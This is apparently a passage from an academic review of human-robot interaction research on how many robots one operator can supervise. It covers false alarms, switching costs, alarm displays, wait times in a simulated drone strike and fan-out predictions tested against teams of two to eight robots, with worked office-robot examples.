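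A false alarm can be more wasteful than an early return. When the operator comes back early and gives the robot a new route, the robot can start another full run. If the operator only checks the robot and finds nothing wrong, the robot still needs its normal visit later. Suppose the operator of the office robots checks each one for five seconds once per round. Each robot then takes 35 seconds of the 150-second round. Five robots would take 175 seconds, so the operator can control only four, because the original schedule had no time to spare.

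Elara and colleagues tested their extended model with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots. Operators either steered a robot directly or sent it from point to point. In both modes, the measured false alarm demand and robot performance largely matched the model's predictions. Where false alarms were common, the extended model estimated performance better than the original model did.

The group then compared an easier and a harder soccer task in *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010), whose first author is the same researcher under another form of the name. The harder task led to more false alarms and lower robot performance, and the predictions were again largely consistent with the measurements. A designer who measured false alarms on an easy task would therefore correct too little for them on a hard one.

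Elara, Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, added false alarms to the fan-out formula. The predicted number of robots dropped significantly in every case they tried, with real and simulated robots and in both control modes. This suggests that unnecessary visits take up enough of an operator's time to matter. Confirming the lower predictions would require comparing them with the number of robots people actually manage, as in the study by Perkins and colleagues. The soccer results support the model's estimates of robot performance more directly than its estimates of fan-out.

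The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as needing help. Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011), in *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, note that their earlier work set the minimum acceptable performance at 50 percent of the robot's peak. Suppose the office robot's performance falls to 60 percent after 90 seconds and 50 percent after 120. With the minimum at 50 percent, a visit after 90 seconds is a false alarm. If the designer raises the minimum to 60 percent, the same visit is on time, because the neglect time is now 90 seconds. The operator can control four robots in both cases, but the original formula overpredicts only in the first. With the 50 percent minimum, the operator might be able to control a fifth robot if a screen showed how well each robot was doing. With the 60 percent minimum, the designer would need a robot that keeps up its performance for longer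 or needs less time per visit.

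## The cost of switching from one robot to another

An operator who returns to every robot on time still has to work out what has happened to it since the last visit. Suppose the office robot's 30 seconds of interaction time came from a trial with one robot, which the operator had followed from the start. With a team, the operator switches from robot B to robot C and needs 10 seconds to see which room C is in, where it was going and what stopped it. Each visit now takes 40 seconds, so the formula gives 120/40 + 1 = 4 robots instead of 5.

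The ten seconds are a switching cost, the time or accuracy an operator loses when turning from one robot to another. If four robots each search for 120 out of every 160 seconds, an average of three are searching at any time, compared with four in the original schedule, so the ten seconds per visit reduce the team's output by a quarter. A fifth robot wouldn't make up for the loss, because robots beyond the predicted number add nothing.

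### The four parts of a visit

Olsen and Wood suggest that interaction time has at least four parts:

- Monitoring and selection: the operator checks all the robots and decides which one to attend to next.
- Context switching: the operator recovers the goals and problems of the chosen robot.
- Problem solving: the operator works out what the robot should do.
- Command expression: the operator uses the mouse or other controls to tell it.

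In the office, the operator notices that C has stopped, remembers that it was on its way to the east corridor, decides to send it round the chairs and drags its goal to a new place. Olsen and Wood point out that ordinary desktop software generally involves only the last two steps. A designer who tests a robot control screen like any other program can easily miss the work that comes from having several robots.

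Monitoring and selection should take longer in a larger team because there are more robots to check. Context switching should also take longer because the robots get into a wider variety of situations. Olsen and Wood saw signs of this in their races, where interaction effort fell as people had fewer robots active. A trial with one robot doesn't involve choosing between robots. If the operator has to do arithmetic between visits to the robot, the trial includes some context switching, but they have only one robot's situation to remember. Interaction time measured this way is therefore likely to be shorter than it would be with a team.

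If the extra time grows with the team, adding robots can make the team perform worse. For example, if the operator glances at every robot for one second before each visit, a visit takes 35 seconds with five robots and 40 seconds with ten. The average number of robots searching peaks at 3.4 in a team of five and falls to 3.0 in a team of ten. If the interaction time were constant, the extra robots would neither raise nor lower this average.

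It is uncertain how quickly switching time grows with the number of robots. In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervised four or eight partly autonomous robots. They took longer to switch to a different kind of task than to repeat the same one, but the number of robots didn't affect this extra time. The study compared switching tasks with repeating them, so finding the right robot could still have taken longer among eight than among four.

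In the game, people took longer to switch between tasks when the robots were more automated, which could offset some of the benefit of a longer neglect time. Suppose engineers double the office robot's neglect time to 240 seconds. With ten seconds of reorientation, the formula gives 240/40 + 1 = 7 robots. If the operator now follows the robots less closely and needs 30 seconds, it gives 240/60 + 1 = 5.

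### Testing a team with switching costs

For a mixed team, a designer can add switching costs to the feasibility check of Crandall and colleagues, which compares each robot's neglect time with the time the other robots need. With SC for the switching cost, the condition for every robot i becomes:

NTᵢ ≥ the sum of (SCⱼ + ITⱼ) over all other robots j

Suppose the operator has two office robots and a drone that watches the outside of the building. The drone can fly alone for 70 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. If switching took no time, the operator could keep all three working, because visits to the two office robots would take 60 seconds. With ten seconds of reorientation per visit, they take 80 seconds, so the drone waits for ten seconds in every round. The office robots don't have to wait, because each can work alone for 120 seconds, and visits to the drone and the other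 office robot take only 70. The designer needs to lengthen the drone's neglect time or shorten the visits to the office robots.

Switching times differ between tasks, so one value per robot may not be enough. Suppose it takes five seconds to switch between two drones or between two office robots, but 15 seconds to switch from one type to the other. With two of each, an operator who alternates between types spends 60 seconds per round on switching. If the operator visits both drones and then both office robots, switching takes 40 seconds. A team could therefore pass or fail the test depending on the order of the visits.

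The result also depends on whether a robot can wait while the operator reorients. The office robot stands in front of the chairs, so the operator can turn to it when its 120 seconds are up. Crandall and colleagues consider a robot whose performance continues to fall during this "switching interval", and they count the interval as part of neglect time. The operator has to turn back early enough to keep the robot's performance above the acceptable minimum. If the office robots' performance also fell during the interval, the operator would have to turn back to each one after 110 seconds. That leaves time for only two other visits of 40 seconds, so the limit would be three robots, not four.

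In *Attention and Communication*, for example, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) imagine one person supervising several cars that drive themselves on ordinary roads but need a remote driver in traffic circles. The operator has to start building a picture of the situation shortly before a car enters the circle.

Nickerson and Skiena also simulated how closely such cars could follow one another if only one at a time could be in a difficult stretch. They measured effective fan-out, which is the number of cars times the time one car needs for the trip, divided by the time all of them need. When 30 percent of the route was difficult, effective fan-out averaged 2.3 if the cars shared a route and 2.8 if they took different ones. But the simulation counted only the time spent in difficult stretches. Nickerson and Skiena expect different routes to require more context switching, so reorientation could cancel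 some or all of the gain from taking different routes.

### Letting an alarm choose the robot

A robot that reports its own problems saves its operator some monitoring. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) asked 16 people to guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving two-digit sums. People either steered the robot directly or gave it waypoints, and the robot sometimes got stuck. Without an alarm, they were significantly slower to deal with a stopped robot when they used waypoints than when they steered directly. The difference disappeared with an alarm that beeped and flashed an icon. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that a more autonomous robot lets its operator become absorbed in something else.

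With a team of robots, the software could also decide which one the operator should help next. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested what they call the attention scheduling hypothesis, that people can follow such decisions without losing efficiency. If it holds, designers can treat the operator like a server in a queue and use standard scheduling methods to get more done.

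The participants searched a simulated office building full of chairs and desks. The robots followed set routes until they reached a point where they failed, and the operator then had to drive them by hand to the next waypoint. The operator also watched the robots' camera pictures for victims and marked them on a map. Each participant did three 15-minute sessions, each with a different display.

The first experiment used six robots and produced data from 30 people. One display had no alarms, one listed every failed robot, and one showed a single alarm at a time, in the order the robots had failed. With the single alarm, operators couldn't see the next alarm until they had fixed the robot or declared it dead. All failures were equally difficult, so the order of repairs shouldn't have mattered. The hypothesis predicts that the two alarm displays will work equally well.

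People covered similar amounts of ground and found similar numbers of victims with all three displays, but responded at different speeds. With the full list, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds before the operator selected them, compared with 1,120 seconds with single alarms and 1,210 with none. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. The delay between a victim appearing on a robot's camera and the operator selecting that robot came to 1,303 seconds with the full list, 1,548 with single alarms and 1,559 with none. This delay was significantly shorter with the full list than with either of the other displays.

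In the second experiment, the software had a chance to improve on people's choices. Thirty people each controlled eight robots, which could get stuck, lose their camera picture, respond to commands two or three seconds late or stop updating their position on the map. Ten other people had practiced the repairs beforehand to show how long each type took. Stuck robots and lost camera pictures were the easiest to fix, and map failures took the longest.

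If several robots are waiting, doing the shortest repair first gets the most done. Suppose three robots need repairs of 10, 20 and 60 seconds. An operator who starts with the shortest repair has two robots working again after 30 seconds, while one who starts with the longest has none working for the first minute. Lewis and colleagues therefore tested a display that showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair. They compared it with the full list and with single alarms shown in order of arrival. The shortest-repair display should do best unless people with the full list already choose the shortest repair first.

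| Measure (per session) | Full list | Shortest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks on the map | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

People fixed slightly fewer failures and took longer to mark victims with the shortest-repair display than with free choice, but neither difference was statistically significant. They made significantly fewer repairs (12 percent) with alarms in order of arrival than with the full list. The order seems to have mattered, because people fixed more failures with the shortest-repair display than with alarms in order of arrival, though this difference narrowly missed significance.

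A disadvantage of the full list was that people who used it left significantly more victims unmarked. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing robots for repair took attention away from the cameras. But people found about the same number of victims with all three displays, so more victims must have come into view with the full list. Some of the extra misses may have occurred because the robots spent more time moving.

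### Chosen and imposed switches

Lewis and colleagues suggest that a switch may take longer when the operator hasn't chosen it. An operator who picks robot C has probably just looked at its camera and seen what is wrong. If an alarm sends the operator to C while he or she is planning a route for D, the operator has to find C on the screen and then work out what is wrong. Suppose this raises the office operator's switching time from 10 to 20 seconds. Each visit then takes 50 seconds, and the operator can control only three robots, even if the software always picks the right one.

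The time from selecting a robot to marking its victim gives some support to this explanation. To mark a victim, the operator has to find the robot on the map and work out which way its camera is pointing, so Lewis and colleagues use this time to measure situation awareness, or how well the operator understands what is going on. In the second experiment, the time was shortest when operators chose for themselves. The first experiment is less clear because the paper's text and summary table conflict. The text gives 17.56 seconds for the full list, 16 for single alarms and 14.91 for no alarms, but the table shows the full list as faster than no alarms.

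Another possibility is that operators sometimes ignored the alarms because the alarms conflicted with their plans. If so, the conflict didn't show up as frustration, since people in the second experiment reported more frustration with the full list than with either display that chose for them.

The experiments also varied how much information people had, as well as who made the choice. The full list showed the condition of every robot, whereas the single alarm showed only one problem. People with the full list could plan ahead, or avoid a switch by fixing a robot that also had a victim in view. A display that listed every failure but highlighted one would separate the effect of missing information from the effect of being told what to do.

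Lewis and colleagues had also wondered whether the alarms sent people to robots that were far apart. Neighboring robots are more likely to share landmarks, so switching between them should take less reorientation. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues went back to the data and calculated the distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. If distance explained the poorer results, people who chose for themselves should have switched between robots that were closer together.

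The jumps were about the same length on average whichever display people used. In the first experiment, the average jump was less than 2 percent longer with the full list than with single alarms. In the second, the averages for the three displays were within 7 percent of each other, and the differences were not significant. Lewis and colleagues conclude that distance doesn't explain the disadvantage of directed attention and that its cause is still unknown. Their results show that a designer can't assume people will work as efficiently when software picks the next robot, but they don't establish that the lack of choice causes the disadvantage.

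### Why logs don't show the switching cost

The reanalysis had to include every switch between robots, because the logs couldn't definitively show whether an operator had selected a robot to fix it, look for a victim or mark one. Lewis and colleagues assumed that switches related to victims would be similar with every display, so any difference in distance would come from the repairs. If the displays also changed how people searched for victims, the average could hide a difference in the repair switches.

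Even when the reason for a switch is clear, a log doesn't show how long the operator took to understand the robot's situation. The software records when the operator selects a robot, but the operator can start studying it earlier. In these experiments, small camera pictures from all the robots ran along the top of the screen. One operator might study robot C's picture for eight seconds, select C and give a command two seconds later. Another might select C at once and study it for ten seconds before giving a command. Both need ten seconds, but the log shows a gap between selection and command of two seconds for the first operator and ten for the second.

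The first command doesn't reliably mark the end of reorientation either. Operators sometimes drove a robot a short way just to see which direction it was facing. A log would record this as control of the robot, although the operator was still working out where it was.

Crandall and colleagues describe the switching interval as ending when the operator has gained awareness and the robot's performance starts to rise. This works as a definition, but a stationary robot's performance can't rise until it gets a new command. By then, the operator has also solved the problem and entered the command, so the interval includes more than context switching.

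Longer intervals in the log mix even more things together. The time from a robot's failure to its selection includes time when the operator was busy elsewhere, hadn't noticed the failure, or was choosing a robot. The time from selection to repair includes reorientation, planning and driving. In the second alarm experiment, this repair time didn't differ significantly between the displays, but imposed switches could still have required more reorientation. If the shortest-repair display gave people more easy repairs, the time saved on driving could have hidden the extra reorientation time. Cummings and Mitchell also didn't measure reorientation time in their study of four simulated drones.

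The practice repairs in the second experiment suggest a way to estimate switching time more closely. Lewis and colleagues had the ten people in that trial control one designated robot at a time to avoid delays from switching. Suppose a stuck robot takes 30 seconds to fix under those conditions and 40 seconds, from selection to repair, in a team of eight. If the operators are equally skilled and the obstacles equally difficult, the extra ten seconds are mostly reorientation. The comparison would still leave out any reorientation before the operator selects the robot, as well as the time spent monitoring and choosing, so working with a team could add more than ten seconds.

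## Vehicles that wait for the operator

A robot that stops in front of a pile of chairs may have to wait because its operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed. The basic formula leaves out this waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell thought that waiting could be dangerous for aircraft on a tight schedule, so they added it to the formula. They then used data from a simulated air strike to estimate how much difference this makes.

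### Queue, awareness and interaction wait

Wait time is how long a vehicle needs attention before it gets it. Part of this is queue wait, when the vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one. If robots B and C stop at the same moment and the operator spends 30 seconds on B first, C has a queue wait of 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell assume that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so the operator has to handle problems that arrive together one after another.

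The rest is awareness wait, which arises because the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help. If C stops while the operator is studying the floor plan, and the operator notices 30 seconds later, C has an awareness wait of 30 seconds. Some problems are harder to notice than a stopped robot. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope. It keeps moving but drifts further and further off course, so there is no obvious moment when the operator should step in.

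The robot also stands still while the operator works out a way round the chairs. Cummings and Mitchell call this interaction wait. They don't add it separately because interaction time already includes it. Steering a robot by hand causes many short interaction waits, while planning a new mission for a drone may cause a much longer one.

### Adding waiting to the formula

The revised formula is

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

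where WT is queue wait plus awareness wait. The three times have to cover the same period, which can be one round of visits or a whole mission.

Cummings and Mitchell put waiting in the denominator because it begins only after the neglect time has run out, when the operator should already be dealing with the vehicle. In their view, waiting effectively lengthens the interaction. Robot C loses a minute of searching whether the operator takes 60 seconds to help it or arrives 30 seconds late and then takes 30 seconds.

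If each office robot waits 30 seconds per round, the formula gives 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3 robots instead of 5. Another 30 seconds of waiting would lower the result to 2.3.

### Four drones and a list of targets

The data came from an experiment in which one person supervised four identical drones during an attack on enemy air defenses. The drones flew themselves and began with a complete plan. At each target, a drone had 10 seconds to start arming its weapon and then another 20 to fire. The original plan brought it there 30 seconds early. The operator monitored the drones and replanned after unexpected events, such as new targets, new threats and breakdowns that forced a drone to return to base. With most versions of the software, the operator also gave the commands to arm and fire. The operator had to answer questions from a simulated commander as well.

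Nine of the twelve participants had experience as pilots, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets. One session had seven events that required replanning, and the other had 13. In the busier session, some events came in groups of two or three within a minute, which made queues more likely.

The experiment compared four versions of the planning display. Each person used only one, so there were three people per version:

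- The table listed each drone's schedule as text, along with the next action the operator should take.
- The timeline showed the schedule as colored bars covering the next 15 minutes.
- The recommending aid added warnings to the timeline about periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested schedule changes to avoid them.
- The veto aid used the timeline and armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

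Mitchell and colleagues reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. They assumed the operator was attending to the selected drone. If that drone had a problem, they counted the time as interaction wait. If the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards, they counted the time as queue wait. They classed all other waiting as awareness wait.

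### How much waiting there was

Some part of the system was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per 30-minute session, or about a fifth of the time. The averages for the separate types of waiting add up to more than this because different drones could wait for different reasons at the same time.

| Type of wait | Mean per session | Standard deviation | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
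|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s | 5% | 11% |
| Awareness | 263.7 s | 239.7 s | 63% | 72% |

Awareness wait was by far the largest part of the total wait. Queue and interaction waits occurred more often, but each lapse of awareness lasted much longer. The revised formula already includes interaction wait in IT, so awareness wait made up almost nine-tenths of the waiting that the formula adds. Awareness wait ranged from 10 seconds in one session to 831 in another, so the average is a poor estimate for any one operator.

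In the busier session, queue wait's share more than doubled, as one would expect when several problems arrive together. Interaction wait didn't change significantly, so its share fell as the other two waits grew.

The awareness figure probably includes some waiting that had other causes. Under the leftover rule, it would also include time when an operator knew that a drone was in trouble but chose to ignore it. Cummings and Mitchell describe awareness wait more narrowly, as time when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Even under that definition, an operator who seems inactive may be thinking about what to do.

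Mitchell and colleagues also added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target, because people on the ground had expected a strike during that time. Their figures for individual targets imply that operators missed about five of the 19 targets in the busier session, so this rule would add about 150 seconds of waiting. But a drone that missed a target because it was still on its way there wasn't necessarily waiting for its operator.

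This rule also affects the correlation between awareness wait and the performance score, which was −0.89, compared with −0.59 for queue wait and −0.26 (not statistically significant) for interaction wait. A missed target both added waiting time and lost points, so awareness wait and the score partly reflect the same failures.

### Why the recommending aid made waiting worse

The recommending aid was designed to prevent queues. If two drones were due to fire at the same time, it highlighted the conflict and suggested moving one of the strikes. The operator could then ask a simulated headquarters for a delay. Yet in the busier session, people with this aid had significantly more queue wait and awareness wait than those with the veto aid. They also had the lowest performance scores.

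Part of the problem was the time people spent asking for delays. Each answer took five seconds, and the operator couldn't make another request in the meantime. The chance of approval was

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86 percent chance of success, but one made a minute ahead had only 12 percent. People knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but not by how much. They often kept asking until the last moment, while other drones needed attention.

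A successful request could also create another conflict later in the schedule, because moving one strike usually changed the drone's arrival times at later targets. The aid's suggestions dealt only with the current conflict, so an operator who followed one could still cause this problem.

Mitchell and colleagues think the highlighting led people to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. In a companion paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell add that the display did not show how uncertain its warnings were. Conflicts predicted for the next five minutes were very likely to happen, while those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. Under pressure, people treated them all as equally likely.

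People neglected the map while they worked on the timeline. Some flew drones through threat areas. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed a strike was due, then found the drone circling over the wrong target. Large queues built up late in the busier sessions, when several difficult problems needed replanning.

Interaction wait was significantly lower with the recommending and veto aids than with the table or the plain timeline. A designer who measured only how quickly people dealt with a drone after selecting it would have considered the recommending aid an improvement. However, only three people used each version, so individual differences may explain part of the result. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the findings for the recommending aid may depend on how they built it.

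### Why waiting continued with the veto aid

Drones waited the least overall when operators had the veto aid. The software handled arming and firing, so a drone that reached the right target on time didn't have to wait for a command. The operator still had to get the drone to the target. When a new threat appeared or a target moved to another drone's list, the software kept following the old plan until the operator noticed and changed it.

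These operators had fewer commands to give but still had little spare attention. They took about as long to answer the commander's questions as people with the table did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators had to work harder to keep track of events because they weren't carrying out the actions themselves.

Automatic firing also carried a risk that barely shows up in wait time. Across all the sessions, operators or their software destroyed eight targets that headquarters had removed from the list, seven of them in the busier session. These strikes were more common with the table and the veto aid than with the other two displays, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because arming and firing took about ten seconds in total, striking a forbidden target could add only about ten seconds of waiting, compared with 30 for missing a legitimate one.

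The revised formula counts only the length of a delay, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge doesn't measure the harm done. If a drone is due to arrive 30 seconds early, a 20-second delay may do no harm, but a 60-second delay can use up the whole strike window.

### What fell by 36 to 67 percent

Cummings and Mitchell calculated fan-out with both formulas, using data from the busier session. Adding wait time lowered the result by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display, and the drop was smallest with the veto aid. For example, a prediction of ten drones would fall to between 3.3 and 6.4.

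The reductions of 36 to 67 percent are differences between two formulas, not between the basic formula's prediction and the number of drones operators controlled. Every operator had four drones in every session, so the experiment couldn't show whether three drones would have worked better or whether anyone could have managed six. Mitchell and colleagues had left the fan-out calculation for future work.

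Adding any waiting time to the denominator lowers fan-out, so only the size of the drop was a finding. A 36 percent drop requires waiting time of at least 0.56 times the interaction time, and a 67 percent drop requires at least twice the interaction time. With the least helpful display, drones therefore waited at least two seconds for attention for every second the operator spent on them.

Cummings and Mitchell say that people with the recommending aid were not effectively controlling their four drones, and that the revised formula captured this while the basic one did not. The poor scores and long waits support this view. But they don't show that the revised formula gave the right number, since people could have struggled with four drones whether their limit was two or three.

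The behavior of overloaded operators is better evidence about capacity. One operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, then tried to rescue its mission while managing the other three, and did badly with all of them. After giving up on that drone's remaining targets, the operator did much better with the rest. Another operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while the person who tried to control all four missed six. These cases suggest that four drones were too many for some people at some moments, but they are only two sessions.

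### Waiting depends on the size of the team

Mitchell and colleagues note that the rate at which tasks reach the operator depends on the number of drones, and they expect the chance of an awareness wait to depend on it too. A waiting time measured with four drones therefore doesn't necessarily apply to eight, yet the revised formula uses a single value to predict fan-out for teams of any size.

Neither paper works out the consequences, but they are easy to calculate for the office robots. Suppose every robot still has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, and the operator always notices at once when a robot stops, so robots wait only in the queue. A designer measures the queueing time for teams of different sizes and puts each result into the revised formula.

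| Robots in the trial | Queue wait per robot per round | Fan-out from the revised formula | Robots searching on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 s | 5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 s | 5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 s | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 30 s | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 90 s | 2 | 4 |

The operator and the robots are the same in every row, but the predicted fan-out falls from five to two. With six robots, each one waits for 30 seconds per round and the formula gives three. But removing one robot is enough to end the waiting. Removing three, to match the formula's result, would reduce the average number of robots searching from 4 to 2.4.

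The revised formula goes wrong here because it counts a robot's waiting as the operator's working time. While C waits, the operator is helping B. The basic formula already counts those 30 seconds as B's interaction time, and the revised one counts them again as C's waiting. The revised formula therefore treats each robot as taking up 60 seconds of the operator's time instead of 30.

Awareness wait causes a different error, because the operator may have time to spare. Suppose a team has five robots and each one stands unnoticed for 30 seconds per round. A round now lasts 180 seconds, of which the operator spends 150 helping robots and has 30 free. The formula again gives three. An average of 3.3 robots are searching in the team of five, compared with 2 in a team of three if each robot still waited for 30 seconds.

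A smaller team might be easier to watch, which would shorten the awareness wait. It could also lengthen the wait by leaving the operator bored, since people lose track of events when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. They conclude that lapses of awareness will always limit the number of vehicles one person can supervise. This is plausible, but an experiment that always used four drones can't show where the limit is.

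Predicting a smaller team still makes sense when waiting is dangerous. An office robot that stands still for 30 seconds loses 30 seconds of searching, but a drone that waits may miss its target or stay within range of enemy fire. Someone planning a strike may prefer three drones that rarely wait to five that get more done on average. To choose the number, the planner needs to know how long drones wait in teams of different sizes. Crandall and Cummings later checked predictions of this kind against teams of two to eight robots.

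One way to repair the formula would be to let WT change with team size. Suppose each robot waits ten seconds longer for every robot after the first. With two robots, WT is ten seconds and the formula predicts four. With four robots, WT is 30 seconds and the formula predicts three. With three robots, WT is 20 seconds and the result is 3.4, which rounds down to three. Three is the only team size that matches its own prediction. However, the repaired formula would still count waiting as the operator's working time.

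### Early returns, switching and waiting together

Suppose the operator gives the office robots errands of only 90 seconds, needs ten seconds to reorient at each visit and keeps each robot waiting for 30 seconds. Adding the switching cost to the revised formula gives

90/(30 + 10 + 30) + 1 = 2.3

or about two robots, instead of the original five.

A designer can't always combine the corrections like this. If the robot can work for 120 seconds and the operator plans to come back after 90, arriving 30 seconds late wastes no robot time, because the robot is still searching. The calculation holds only if the robot stops after 90 seconds, as it does when it reaches the end of a short errand. The designer also has to check that the measured interaction time doesn't already include the ten seconds of reorientation.

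Even when the robots do stop after 90 seconds, two may be too few. If the robots wait only in the queue and the times are constant, the designer must have measured the wait of 30 seconds per round with four robots, because four visits of 40 seconds take 160 seconds and each robot needs only 130 seconds for its errand and its visit. With three robots, the visits take 120 seconds, so no robot has to wait. The average number searching is 2.25 with four robots, 2.1 with three and 1.4 with two. A designer who followed the revised formula would give up a third of the output that three robots could achieve without waiting.

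## Predictions checked against teams of two to eight robots

A test of predicted capacity has to use teams of different sizes, and the air-strike experiment always used four drones. In 2007, Crandall and Cummings tested teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They looked for the team size at which results stopped improving and compared it with the predictions of four methods.

The researchers judged the methods by accuracy and consistency. A prediction is accurate if it is close to what people achieve. A method is consistent if it gives the same prediction whatever team size the data came from, so a designer who has only watched people control two robots should get the same answer as one who has watched them control eight. A method can be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it always predicts two robots when people can control five.

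### Fetching objects from a maze

Twelve people, ten of them students, used robots to get objects out of a maze in eight-minute sessions. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end. The operator dragged a marker to show a robot where to go, and the robot planned a route, which the operator could change. The robots started without a map and built a shared one as they explored.

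When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a particular city on a map of the United States before the robot could pick the object up. The map search stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. The operator then sent the robot to one of two exits. Labels beside the robots' buttons showed which robots had arrived, reached an object or needed to leave.

Each person did one session with each team size and then repeated two of them. The best scorer won a $100 gift certificate, so people had a reason to try hard, as in Olsen and Wood's races.

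Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots, then leveled off at about three objects above the two-robot average. The difference between four and six robots narrowly missed statistical significance, so it isn't certain exactly where the plateau began. The count understates how much more the larger teams did, because they fetched more objects from deep in the maze and every object counted the same.

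Losses rose sharply when teams grew from four robots to six. Operators lost robots when they misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, or when they had too many robots in the maze near the end. But teams of six also collected more objects, so Crandall and Cummings put the measured capacity at between four and six. The best team size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. The score valued them equally, but if a robot were worth ten objects, the best team would probably be smaller.

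A shortage of visible objects may have contributed to the plateau. Operators could see only six objects at the start, and two more appeared each minute, so a team of eight began with more robots than known objects. With more objects in view, the number collected might have kept rising as teams grew beyond six robots.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) describes a larger study, in which 64 people carried out the same kind of mission. The number of objects again increased with team size up to six robots and no further. But losses increased significantly both from two robots to four and from four to six, so the divide was less clear than in the first study.

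In an earlier report with the same title, Crandall and Cummings (2008) looked at why people did worse with eight robots than with six. An operator who ignored two of the eight should have done just as well as with six. Some people did leave robots unused, but the average operator sent more than six into the maze within the first minute. In the last minute, operators with eight robots changed far more routes and tasks than those with six, because they had realized, often too late, that too many robots were still inside. People therefore scored lower with eight robots partly because they misjudged how many they could control.

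### What the four methods predicted

The average times used in the predictions come from *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), a conference paper on the 12-person experiment. Wait time here is how long a robot stood at its destination before the operator turned to it.

| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time |
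|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s |

The next table compares the four predictions. The predictions in the first three columns follow from the average times above, and the last column gives the results that Crandall and Cummings report. The calculation counts a robot as active whenever it isn't waiting.

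| Measured condition | Active-robot count | NT/IT + 1 | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Performance-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 4 robots | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 6 robots | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 8 robots | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3 |

Calculating from averages gives results slightly different from the published ones. For the two-robot team, the basic formula, NT/IT + 1, gives 2.2 from the averages, but Crandall and Cummings report 2.45. Their later paper places the six-robot prediction just inside the range of four to six.

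The active-robot count was inconsistent because it can't exceed the number of robots in the trial. It was reasonable only with eight robots, when each robot waited half the time and about four were working at once, but even then it did not measure the best team size.

The basic formula's prediction nearly doubled between the smallest and largest teams, almost entirely because neglect time increased. Interaction time hardly changed. A designer who had tested two robots would have concluded that one person could control only two, but people collected significantly more objects with four, so the formula failed as an upper bound in the two-robot condition. With eight robots, the formula predicted 4.3, which is within the measured range.

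The wait-time formula was the most consistent of the four, but it always predicted fewer than two robots. It was consistent because neglect time and wait time both rose with team size, and the two increases offset each other. If neglect time had stayed at 22.3 seconds while waits grew as they did, the prediction would have fallen from 1.8 robots for a team of two to 1.3 for a team of eight. Crandall and Cummings noticed this offset and wanted other researchers to check whether it happens elsewhere. It doesn't happen in the office example, where neglect time is fixed.

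Crandall and Cummings took the result as a sign that good predictions need a measure of how operators divide their attention, which the basic formula lacks. They may be right, but the wait-time formula is weak evidence for this because a different task could disrupt the balance between the two times.

### Counting performance as well as time

The fourth method, from the 2005 paper by Crandall and colleagues, estimates how much the team gets done. It takes into account how well a robot performs during a visit and while the operator is away. For each possible neglect time, it calculates the robot's average performance over a full cycle:

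V = (IT × P₁ + NT × P₀)/(IT + NT)

where P₁ is the robot's average performance during the interaction and P₀ its average while the operator is away. The method then looks for the combination of times that gives the team the highest total performance and still lets the operator reach every robot in time. After repeating this for every team size, the method takes the size at which the total stops rising as the predicted fan-out.

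Suppose every visit takes 30 seconds, and a robot averages 80 percent of its best performance if the operator returns after 60 seconds, 65 percent after 90 and 50 percent after 120. With three robots, the operator can return to each after 60 seconds, and the total is 2.4 times the best performance of one robot. With four, the operator returns after 90 seconds and the total is 2.6. With five, the total falls to 2.5, so the operator would do better to ignore one robot, and the predicted fan-out is four.

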